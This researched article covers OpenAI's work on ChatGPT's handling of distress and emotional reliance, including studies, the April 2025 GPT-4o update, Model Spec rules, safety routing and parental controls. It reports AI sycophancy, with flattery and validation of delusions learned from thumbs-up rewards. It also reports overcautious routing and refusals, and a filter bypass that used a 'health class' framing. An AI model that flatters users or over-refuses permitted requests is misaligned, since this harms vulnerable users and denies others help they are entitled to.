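# OpenAI's 2025 program on ChatGPT, mental health and emotional reliance

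## Why OpenAI began the program and whom it consulted

ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot from the American company OpenAI. In April 2025 about 500 million people used it each week, many of them for personal advice. That year OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of mental distress or who have grown strongly attached to it. The company consulted clinicians, revised its published rules for model behavior, retrained the model most users get, and estimated how many users show such signs. It acted because of three problems: sycophancy, "AI psychosis" and emotional reliance.

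Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. It grows out of training on human approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a model can learn to write replies that raters prefer but that are no better. In spring 2025, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts the exchange in an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, citing Bloomberg's report.

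"AI psychosis" is a press term, not a diagnosis, for delusions or mania that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Landymore's *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users* mentions people who were jailed or involuntarily hospitalized after becoming entranced by ChatGPT. Press cases like these cannot show whether the chatbot caused an episode, worsened one already under way, or attracted someone who was falling ill.

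OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. The sample conversation in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) begins with a user who likes talking to AIs more than to real people. OpenAI wants the model to thank the user, explain that it can add to human company but not replace it, and ask what makes these conversations feel easier.

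### The March 2025 studies

OpenAI was studying emotional use of ChatGPT before the public trouble started. In March 2025 it published two linked studies with the MIT Media Lab.

For the first study, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analyzed more than 3 million real conversations. To protect privacy, no person read them. A language model answered fixed questions about each one, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether the assistant used a pet name. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day.

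Power users showed more emotional signals on every measure, but the signals were concentrated in a few of them. Of roughly 6,000 power users who talked mostly in English, the majority almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The signals appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The team also collected 4,076 survey replies, in which only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Those who did tended to show more emotional signals in their conversations. The sample consisted of voice users and deliberately overrepresented the heaviest ones, so the proportions do not apply to ChatGPT's users as a whole.

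The second study was a randomized trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The team recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice, and a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal prompts, non-personal prompts, and free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use.

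By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. The researchers also name holidays and seasons as possible causes.

The link between time spent and worse outcomes is more relevant to what OpenAI did later. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 27.65. People who used it for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month (regression coefficient on daily time 0.03), socialized less (−0.05), depended more on the chatbot (0.10) and showed more problematic use (0.04), all with p-values below 0.0001.

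The link between longer use and loneliness is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Long sessions may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have talked longer, or something else, such as a breakup or a lost job, may have caused both. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's loneliness at the start, which accounts for people who arrived lonely and stayed lonely, but not for someone whose life got worse in the second week and who then turned to the chatbot. Whatever the cause, very heavy use can still help identify people who may be struggling.

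At equal usage time, people randomly assigned a voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text, though the advantage faded with longer daily use. This comparison needs some care because the assignment also affected usage time, which was 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Holding time constant therefore removes part of the assignment's effect.

A more direct causal test came in November 2026. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference persisted two weeks after people resumed using AI. The two-week group also met more people in person and spent more time socializing.

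So giving up AI can reduce loneliness modestly, at least for a while. In this trial, 84.4% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity, and some described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. The result suggests that AI displaces ordinary contact, which is not quite the harm OpenAI was worried about, because it can happen without emotional attachment to a chatbot.

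### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A month after the two studies appeared, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company withdrew the update within days. Its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Its longer post of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training in some detail.

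To update a model, OpenAI first fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, user preferences and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's final behavior.

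For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal built from users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new signal favored agreeable answers because users sometimes reward agreement. The company called this an early assessment. It gave no weights or experimental results, so outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed.

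The resulting model did more than flatter. By OpenAI's own description it validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks:

- Offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those that OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. They included high-stakes questions about suicide and health, but an over-agreeable personality could not block a launch.
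- In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers found that the model "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because one of its measures was thumbs-up clicks, and the update had trained the model partly to earn them. OpenAI launched the update because users reacted well to it, despite testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call." The company was already researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its release process.

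The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" more than they had a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

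### From the first promises to the October report

That summer the press reported more and more cases of delusion. For over a month, Landymore writes, OpenAI answered reporters' questions with the same prepared statement. Its public steps then came quickly:

- **August 4, 2025:** OpenAI published a post on healthy use. It admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize delusion or emotional dependency, introduced reminders to take breaks and announced an advisory group.
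- **August 26:** The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, filed the first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT.
- **September 2:** OpenAI set out a plan for the next 120 days.
- **Late September:** Parental controls arrived.
- **October 3:** OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, the one users get unless they pick another, to respond better to distress.
- **October 14:** The company presented its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI.
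- **October 27:** It published its report on sensitive conversations, with estimates of how common they are.

OpenAI began the program before the lawsuit, introducing break reminders and promising an advisory group three weeks earlier. In its September plan, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company said the work was already under way. But it published that plan, with its 120-day window and promise of parental controls within a month, only a week after the suit. The suit seems likely to have sped up the work, although OpenAI has not said so.

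### The clinicians and the council

OpenAI consulted two outside groups with different roles. One is the Global Physician Network, a pool of clinicians whose work is used in training and testing models. It grew out of earlier projects such as HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle health questions. In early September 2025, the network had more than 250 physicians, of whom more than 90 had contributed to research on mental health. By late October, OpenAI put the total at nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practiced in 60 countries, with more than 170 supporting the mental health work.

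Those 170 or so were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. They wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, analyzed model responses clinically, rated the safety of responses from different models, or advised on the general approach. The figure includes anyone who did at least one of these things in the preceding months, however much they did, and OpenAI's report doesn't give a count for each task. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* put the number of mental health experts the company works with at more than 260.

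The Expert Council is much smaller and less directly involved in training. Its role, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), is to advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists the eight members at launch. By mid-2026, OpenAI's page listed six.

| Member | Affiliation or background | Listed in mid-2026 |
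|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard Medical School; young people's social media use | Yes |
| Mathilde Cerioli | everyone.AI, a nonprofit; children's cognitive and emotional development | Yes |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Georgia Tech; online technology and mental health | Yes |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Hunter College and Arcade Therapeutics; digital games for mental health | Yes |
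| Sara Johansen | Stanford University | No |
| David Mohr | Northwestern University; technology for treating depression and anxiety | Yes |
| Andrew K. Przybylski | University of Oxford | No |
| Robert K. Ross | Former head of The California Endowment; pediatrics and public health | Yes |

The page gives no reason for the change. Johansen had joined OpenAI by August 2026 as head of mental health and well-being product policy, which would explain her absence but not Przybylski's.

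The council has no vote or veto over OpenAI's decisions. When OpenAI introduced the members, it wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Before the formal launch, though, individual members helped OpenAI choose which parental controls to build first, and their feedback shaped the tone of the messages that parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) also credits the council and the physician network with helping on a planned feature that alerts a person an adult user has chosen.

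ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) relayed a criticism from the technology site Ars Technica that the council had no suicide-prevention specialist, even though a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide was part of the background. OpenAI does not appear to have responded directly. Its announcement of the council listed crisis intervention among the physician network's fields, and in a later post on sensitive conversations OpenAI described network members with expertise in suicide prevention and self-harm. This partly answers the criticism, since these specialists were available to help shape ChatGPT's responses, but none sat on the council, which OpenAI set up to advise on its broader approach.

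### The dispute over adult mode

In October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. The company briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026. The members unanimously opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach," citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

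OpenAI told the council that it intended to go ahead anyway. The members had reason to worry about minors, because the company's age-prediction system at one point misclassified about 12 percent of them as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate could have admitted about 12 million of them. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI replied to the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

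In early March OpenAI postponed the launch, saying it had work that was a higher priority for more users. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, attributes the retreat to pressure from staff, investors and advisors. OpenAI said it shelved the feature because it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

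That reason closely matches the council's first objection, so the advice may well have had some influence. But OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after the unanimous warning, and stopped only once employees and investors had objected too. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, an article published in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica on September 6, 2026, reported that OpenAI was still studying adult mode, had no launch date and was keeping its existing restrictions on erotic content.

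## The rules for ChatGPT's responses and the safeguards around them

OpenAI used the same five steps for each kind of sensitive conversation it worked on: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI lists them roughly as follows:

1. Define the problem by mapping the kinds of harm that could occur.
2. Begin to measure it, with test conversations, data from real ones and user research.
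3. Validate the definitions and policies with outside mental health and safety experts.
4. Mitigate the risk by training the model further and changing the product.
5. Measure again, and iterate where the results fall short.

The steps rely on what OpenAI calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides, each describing the signs of one kind of sensitive conversation and the desired and undesired responses. The concern that some people get too attached to chatbots is too vague to train a model on, so the emotional reliance taxonomy separates healthy engagement from exclusive attachment that harms the rest of a user's life. OpenAI can then train the model to respond the way it wants in the second case, with help from clinicians who write ideal responses.

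OpenAI uses the same distinctions to grade test responses. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that a second language model checks each response for content that OpenAI's policies disallow. The company built two new test sets for this program, one on emotional reliance and one on isolated delusions, psychosis and mania. It also added both subjects to the baseline tests for future models.

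The taxonomies shape both training and grading, so good scores would not reveal a mistake in them. Outside review is the main protection against such mistakes. The October report describes the taxonomies but does not reproduce them, so the public has to judge OpenAI's choices mostly from the Model Spec and a few sample responses.

### What the Model Spec requires

OpenAI (2025) published a revised Model Spec on October 27, the same day as its report. Most of the document consists of defaults that developers or users can change. "Root" rules rank above these defaults, and no system message, developer or user can override them. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, it created this level in September 2025 by renaming the old top level, "platform", and placing it above OpenAI's own system messages.

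The October revision changed the root rules in three ways. OpenAI described the changes as making longstanding goals more explicit.

The first change is that the model should now respond protectively when context strongly suggests a risk of suicide, even if the user never mentions it. In one of the Spec's examples, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope. OpenAI wants the model to express concern and point to a crisis line, and it counts sympathizing and then naming a hardware store as a violation.

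The second change extends the self-harm section to delusions and mania. The model should affirm the user's feelings, but not any "ungrounded belief" that might lead to mental or emotional distress.

The third is a new section called "Respect real-world ties". It tells the model to support the user's connection to the wider world, even if the user sees the model as a companion, and forbids any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful human contact. The model may not start flirting or otherwise push for more emotional closeness. If a user confesses romantic feelings, the model may answer warmly that such feelings are fine so long as they don't harm the user's relationships or make the user withdraw from what matters in life. It may not reply that it feels a special connection too. If a user talks of giving up on friends, the model should suggest telling those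 friends how the user feels, and should not offer itself as the alternative.

Since this is a root rule, a company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models can't instruct them to ignore it. The Spec's more general advice on mental health conversations is that the model should acknowledge feelings, avoid diagnosing, and never change the subject or quit the conversation. This advice has a lower, "user" level of authority, so users can override it with an explicit instruction. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its models do not yet fully comply.

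### Feelings and beliefs

Three of the Spec's examples show how OpenAI wants the model to handle delusions and mania.

| The user's situation | Response OpenAI wants | Response OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Believes that TV newscasters can read their thoughts; shows no distress | Notes the apparent link, suggests that minds can find patterns in coincidences, and asks about times when the newscasters mentioned nothing related | Agrees that the newscasters seem to pick up the user's thoughts, and asks whether certain channels do it more |
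| Believes the same, finds it stressful, and asks why the newscasters might be targeting them | Sympathizes, declines to supply reasons, explains that such experiences can be a symptom of stress, and suggests a clinician or trusted person and crisis services | Confirms the targeting and suggests hidden microphones, cameras and satellites |
| Feels incredible after two nights without sleep, senses universal truths, and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow | Acknowledges the energy, points out the lack of sleep and the possible impulsiveness, and suggests rest and talking to someone | Celebrates the energy and lists cheap flights |

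Acknowledging a feeling means responding to an emotion the user really has, such as fear or excitement, while affirming a belief means treating it as true. In the first example, the good and bad responses open similarly, by remarking on the link the user has noticed. They differ most in the question that follows. The good response asks for evidence against the belief, and the bad one asks for more evidence in its favor.

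In the second example, the user is distressed. The Spec repeats the response it approved for the calm user but marks it as having "minor issues" because the response ignores the user's stress. The user has also asked for reasons, and any reason the model gave would imply that the targeting is real.

The line between acknowledging and affirming a belief is less clear than it looks in the table. The approved response to the calm user begins by agreeing that it "really seems like" they have noticed a strong link, which someone already convinced could take as support. OpenAI's own examples also differ in how directly they contradict a delusion. The response to the distressed TV viewer never denies the belief outright, but in the October report's sample conversation, ChatGPT plainly tells a user terrified of aircraft overhead that no outside force can steal or insert thoughts. The clinicians who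 rated responses for OpenAI also disagreed fairly often, reaching the same verdict in 71 to 77 percent of cases.

The Iceland example raises the question of paternalism. Adults may take impulsive trips, and the Spec elsewhere promises to maximize users' autonomy. The case for holding back is that mania impairs judgment and the user loses little by waiting. Holding back is also a mild intervention, because a user determined to go can find a flight elsewhere within minutes.

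### The October 3 update and safety routing

OpenAI put much of this into practice before it published the new rules. On October 3, 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, training it to detect signs of distress more accurately, calm the conversation and point people to crisis resources.

The update also changed safety routing, which sends sensitive messages to a model other than the one the user selected. In its September plan, OpenAI had promised to send conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before answering. In its tests, these models had followed safety guidelines more consistently. According to the release notes, GPT-5 Instant handled such conversations just as well after October 3, so the router began sending them to that model to give users faster answers.

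Users noticed the routing in late September, and many were angry. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Turley said that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder pointed out that this was much broader than the "acute distress" in OpenAI's earlier announcement.

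A user called Lex found that ChatGPT often sent even harmless emotional prompts, as well as questions about its own persona or awareness, to a stricter model labeled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Lex's independently published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, which The Decoder cites, is based on telemetry, the technical data that ChatGPT sends to a user's browser or app. The analysis can't show how often the router misrouted prompts across all conversations.

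Paying users complained mainly that they couldn't turn routing off and often couldn't tell when it had happened. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". On OpenAI's forum, a subscriber wrote in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* that the chat stayed locked on the stricter model whatever they did, which contradicts Turley's description of a temporary switch.

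The complaints continued into November, when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its new GPT-5.1 model and received more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. Users reported being switched to another model after they vented about work or role-played violence in Dungeons & Dragons. Some neurodivergent users said the changes made a tool they relied on in daily life less dependable. OpenAI answered few of the questions but promised to work on the feedback. The Decoder cautions that the forum attracts unusually engaged users, while the router was meant for a much broader public.

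An off switch would satisfy the people who complained, but the people the router is meant to protect could use it too, such as someone whose delusions an older model has been affirming. That is a good reason to override the choice of a user in acute distress, but a much weaker one when the user is complaining about a boss. OpenAI could keep routing and still meet the objection about secrecy by labeling each switched response. By November it seems to have done this at least some of the time, because users reported answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini".

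### What became of GPT-4o

Many of the angriest users wanted GPT-4o, the model whose sycophantic update OpenAI had withdrawn in April. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched on August 7, 2025, then restored it after paying subscribers protested. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. The company explained that newer models offered more warmth and customization, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate the model's following, since OpenAI had restored it for paying users and most people use ChatGPT for free. In the announcement, OpenAI did not cite safety as a reason, but it did promise to address "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", which concedes part of the critics' case.

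Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. On February 17, OpenAI also removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the version closest to the one in ChatGPT, from its service for developers. An older version from November 2024 was still available there as of August 2026.

Those last details come from *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from X. Of the posts clear enough to classify, only 7.9 percent were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and similar changes to the model, while 15.3 percent were mainly about OpenAI's handling of the dispute and whether users could trust the company. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7 percent cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and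 28.2 percent cited the lack of an equivalent alternative. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, so they represent committed campaigners rather than GPT-4o's users in general. Wu also relied on a language model to classify the posts.

A smaller study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts, or 27 percent. Other users described losing, without warning, work routines they had carefully built around GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to fight its retirement, which would make the attachment itself a safety concern. The warning may apply to some of the campaigners, but a fond post about GPT-4o doesn't by itself show emotional reliance as OpenAI defines it.

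### Break reminders

Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown users reminders to take a break during long sessions. Only the user sees the reminders, and the user can continue the session. In its descriptions, OpenAI doesn't specify how long a session must last before a reminder appears or how often people stop.

Research on heavy use supports short breaks only indirectly. Neither the trial by OpenAI and MIT nor the 2026 experiment on giving up AI assistants tested them, and two weeks without AI is a far bigger change than a pause in one session.

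### Parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI released parental controls on September 29, 2025, and described them in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). A parent and a teenager aged 13 or older link their accounts by invitation. The parent can then turn off features such as memory and chat history and set "quiet hours" when ChatGPT is unavailable. Stricter content rules, on by default, limit graphic content, dangerous viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only the parent can turn these rules off.

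Parents cannot read their teenager's conversations, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, but they may receive an alert if an automated system and then trained reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm. In *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), OpenAI promises to share only what a parent or emergency responder needs to protect the teenager. This leaves a teenager some room to discuss things they wouldn't tell a parent, but a worried parent may learn little. In July 2026 OpenAI added an alert for when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update to the announcement's Swedish edition, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025).

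The obvious gap is that linking requires the teenager's permission. If the teenager refuses, the parent gets no alerts. Evidence on whether alerts reach linked parents is thin and contradictory:

- In BrightCanary's *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls*, a tester posing as a 13-year-old repeatedly claimed to have a gun and to be planning to hurt themselves and others. No alert had come after 48 hours.
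- AirDroid tested messages about self-harm in June 2026 and received alerts within two minutes. It also got past the filter on extreme beauty ideals by adding that the request was "for a health class presentation".

Both companies sell software for monitoring children, so they have an interest in finding gaps. A few informal tests also cannot establish how reliable the alerts are.

Age prediction is meant to protect teenagers whose parents have not linked an account. The system estimates whether each user is under 18, and OpenAI had introduced it in most markets by January 2026. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT switches on the teen experience for users predicted to be minors, even if they entered an adult's date of birth. OpenAI's stated policy is to treat users as minors when it is uncertain of their age.

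The system can misclassify a minor as an adult, the error at issue in the dispute over adult mode, and leave that person without the teen protections. It can also misclassify an adult as a minor, who then has to verify their age to regain full access. Leaning toward the teen experience reduces the first error but increases the second, which burdens adults who would rather not prove their age to a chatbot company.

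In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec. Under these principles, the model should refuse to help conceal harm and should encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults. By August 2026 the company was calling its under-18 version ChatGPT for Teens. Child-safety experts told Bonifacic that OpenAI must first prove it can be trusted (*Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media called the product an unacceptable risk after its tests found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026).

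### Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact extends the idea of a parental alert to adults, but the user chooses who receives it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature on May 7. A user names one adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case and aims to finish within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message.

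The message gives only the general reason for concern, without details or transcripts of the chat, and asks the contact to check in. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that ChatGPT warns the user before any conversation goes to these reviewers. The warning makes the process more open, but it could also lead someone who wants to avoid an alert to be more guarded next time.

The feature's greatest weakness is that people must set it up in advance, and many may not know it exists. A reporter for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) asked several existing users, and none had heard about it from ChatGPT. A colleague created a new account and saw no mention of it either. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type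 about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

Suicide-prevention specialists gave NPR mixed views. Ursula Whiteside, whose nonprofit runs peer support groups, found the setup fairly simple. People in her focus groups had asked for something similar that they could arrange while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, was less sure it would reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Such people often believe they burden others, and she doubted a chatbot's suggestion could overcome that belief. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins thought OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

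### Safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries" on May 14 so that ChatGPT can consider signs of danger from a user's earlier conversations. Without that context, a question about where to buy rope looks ordinary, even if the same user described suicidal thoughts in another chat two days earlier. The summaries are short factual notes written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they don't help ChatGPT notice a delusion or an unhealthy attachment that develops over many chats.

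In OpenAI's tests of risk spread across several conversations, the update improved safe responses by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others. The number of remaining unsafe responses is hard to estimate without the starting rates. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries.

Safety summaries raise a harder privacy question than Trusted Contact, because OpenAI's post doesn't mention an opt-in or a way for users to see or correct what the summaries record about them. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety, but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT refuse or redirect a harmless question for reasons the user cannot see.

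## How OpenAI measured distress and improvement

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress in a given week and how much better the retrained default model responds to those users. To estimate the number of users, OpenAI's systems search production traffic (real conversations) for these signs. OpenAI measures improvement using both production traffic and offline evaluations on difficult conversations.

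### How many users show signs of distress

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even tiny percentages stand for a lot of people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
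| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, since one person can be both suicidal and strongly attached to ChatGPT. If the estimates are right, the groups include between 1.2 million and just under 3 million different people in total. OpenAI said these were its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved.

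Signs this rare are hard to count. If 7 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector with 90 percent recall, meaning that it catches 90 percent of real cases, would find about 6 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the other 9,993 users, it would add about 10 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its flags that are real cases, would be about 39 percent, and its raw count of about 16 would be more than double the true number.

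A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. If it caught half of the real cases and wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of everyone else, about 78 percent of its flags would be correct. In a footnote, OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It gives no precision or recall for its own detectors and doesn't say whether it corrected its estimates for either kind of error, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

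Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, thinks OpenAI's estimates are too low. He argues that 0.07 percent is at most a tenth of the rate of psychosis and mania in the general population. He also compares OpenAI's 0.15 percent with the roughly 5 percent of people who are suicidal in a given year. He thinks either the detectors miss many cases or most people in these states don't show it in their messages.

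Part of the gap in the suicide figures comes from comparing a week with a year. If each of those 5 percent were suicidal for only one week, the weekly figure would be about 0.1 percent, which is less than OpenAI's estimate. If they were all suicidal all year, it would be 5 percent. The actual figure is probably well above 0.1 percent because, as Mowshowitz points out, suicidal thoughts often persist. But OpenAI's estimate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, and many people with suicidal thoughts have no plan or never mention them to a chatbot. Similarly, someone can live with bipolar disorder for decades and be manic for only a few weeks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the detectors work badly, but it is a good reason not to treat 0.07 percent as the share of users who are psychotic or manic.

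Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has called on the company to publish such figures regularly. Regular figures would be more useful than a single estimate because they could show a rise after a new model comes out, even if the detector were always wrong by the same proportion. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate of affected users. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, so if the rates had stayed the same, each of the 0.15 percent groups would have grown to at least 1.5 million people.

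### The results of the October update

OpenAI measured the October 3 update in three ways. An "undesired response" here is one that does not fully comply with OpenAI's taxonomy for that kind of conversation.

| Subject | Undesired responses in production traffic | Undesired responses according to clinicians | Automated compliance score on hard test conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% fewer | 39% fewer (677 responses) | 27% → 92% |
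| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer (630 responses) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer (507 responses) | 50% → 97% |

Converting the automated scores to failure rates makes them easier to compare with the other columns. A rise from 27 to 92 percent means failures fell from 73 to 8 percent, a drop of 89 percent. The equivalent drops are 61 percent for suicide and self-harm and 94 percent for emotional reliance. In every row, the clinicians found the smallest improvement.

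The baselines explain some of this. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August 15 version of GPT-5. OpenAI built the automated tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, which guarantees older models a low score. The automated tests can therefore show a larger improvement, even though GPT-4o's reputation for sycophancy might make it seem the easier model to improve on. A model's responses also vary between attempts, so some of the old failures were due to chance, and a new model of the same overall quality would pass some of those cases.

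The production figures should be closer to what users experienced, but they rely on the same imperfect detection of rare conversations. OpenAI attributes the 65 percent drop for suicide and self-harm to additional safeguards as well as the improved model, so retraining alone may have achieved less.

OpenAI also left out the starting rates for both the traffic and the clinicians' ratings. If clinicians had rejected 30 percent of GPT-4o's responses, a 39 percent reduction would still leave about 18 percent rejected. That would be a poor result in ordinary conversations, but it is less alarming in the deliberately difficult ones the clinicians reviewed.

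### Doubts about the test scores

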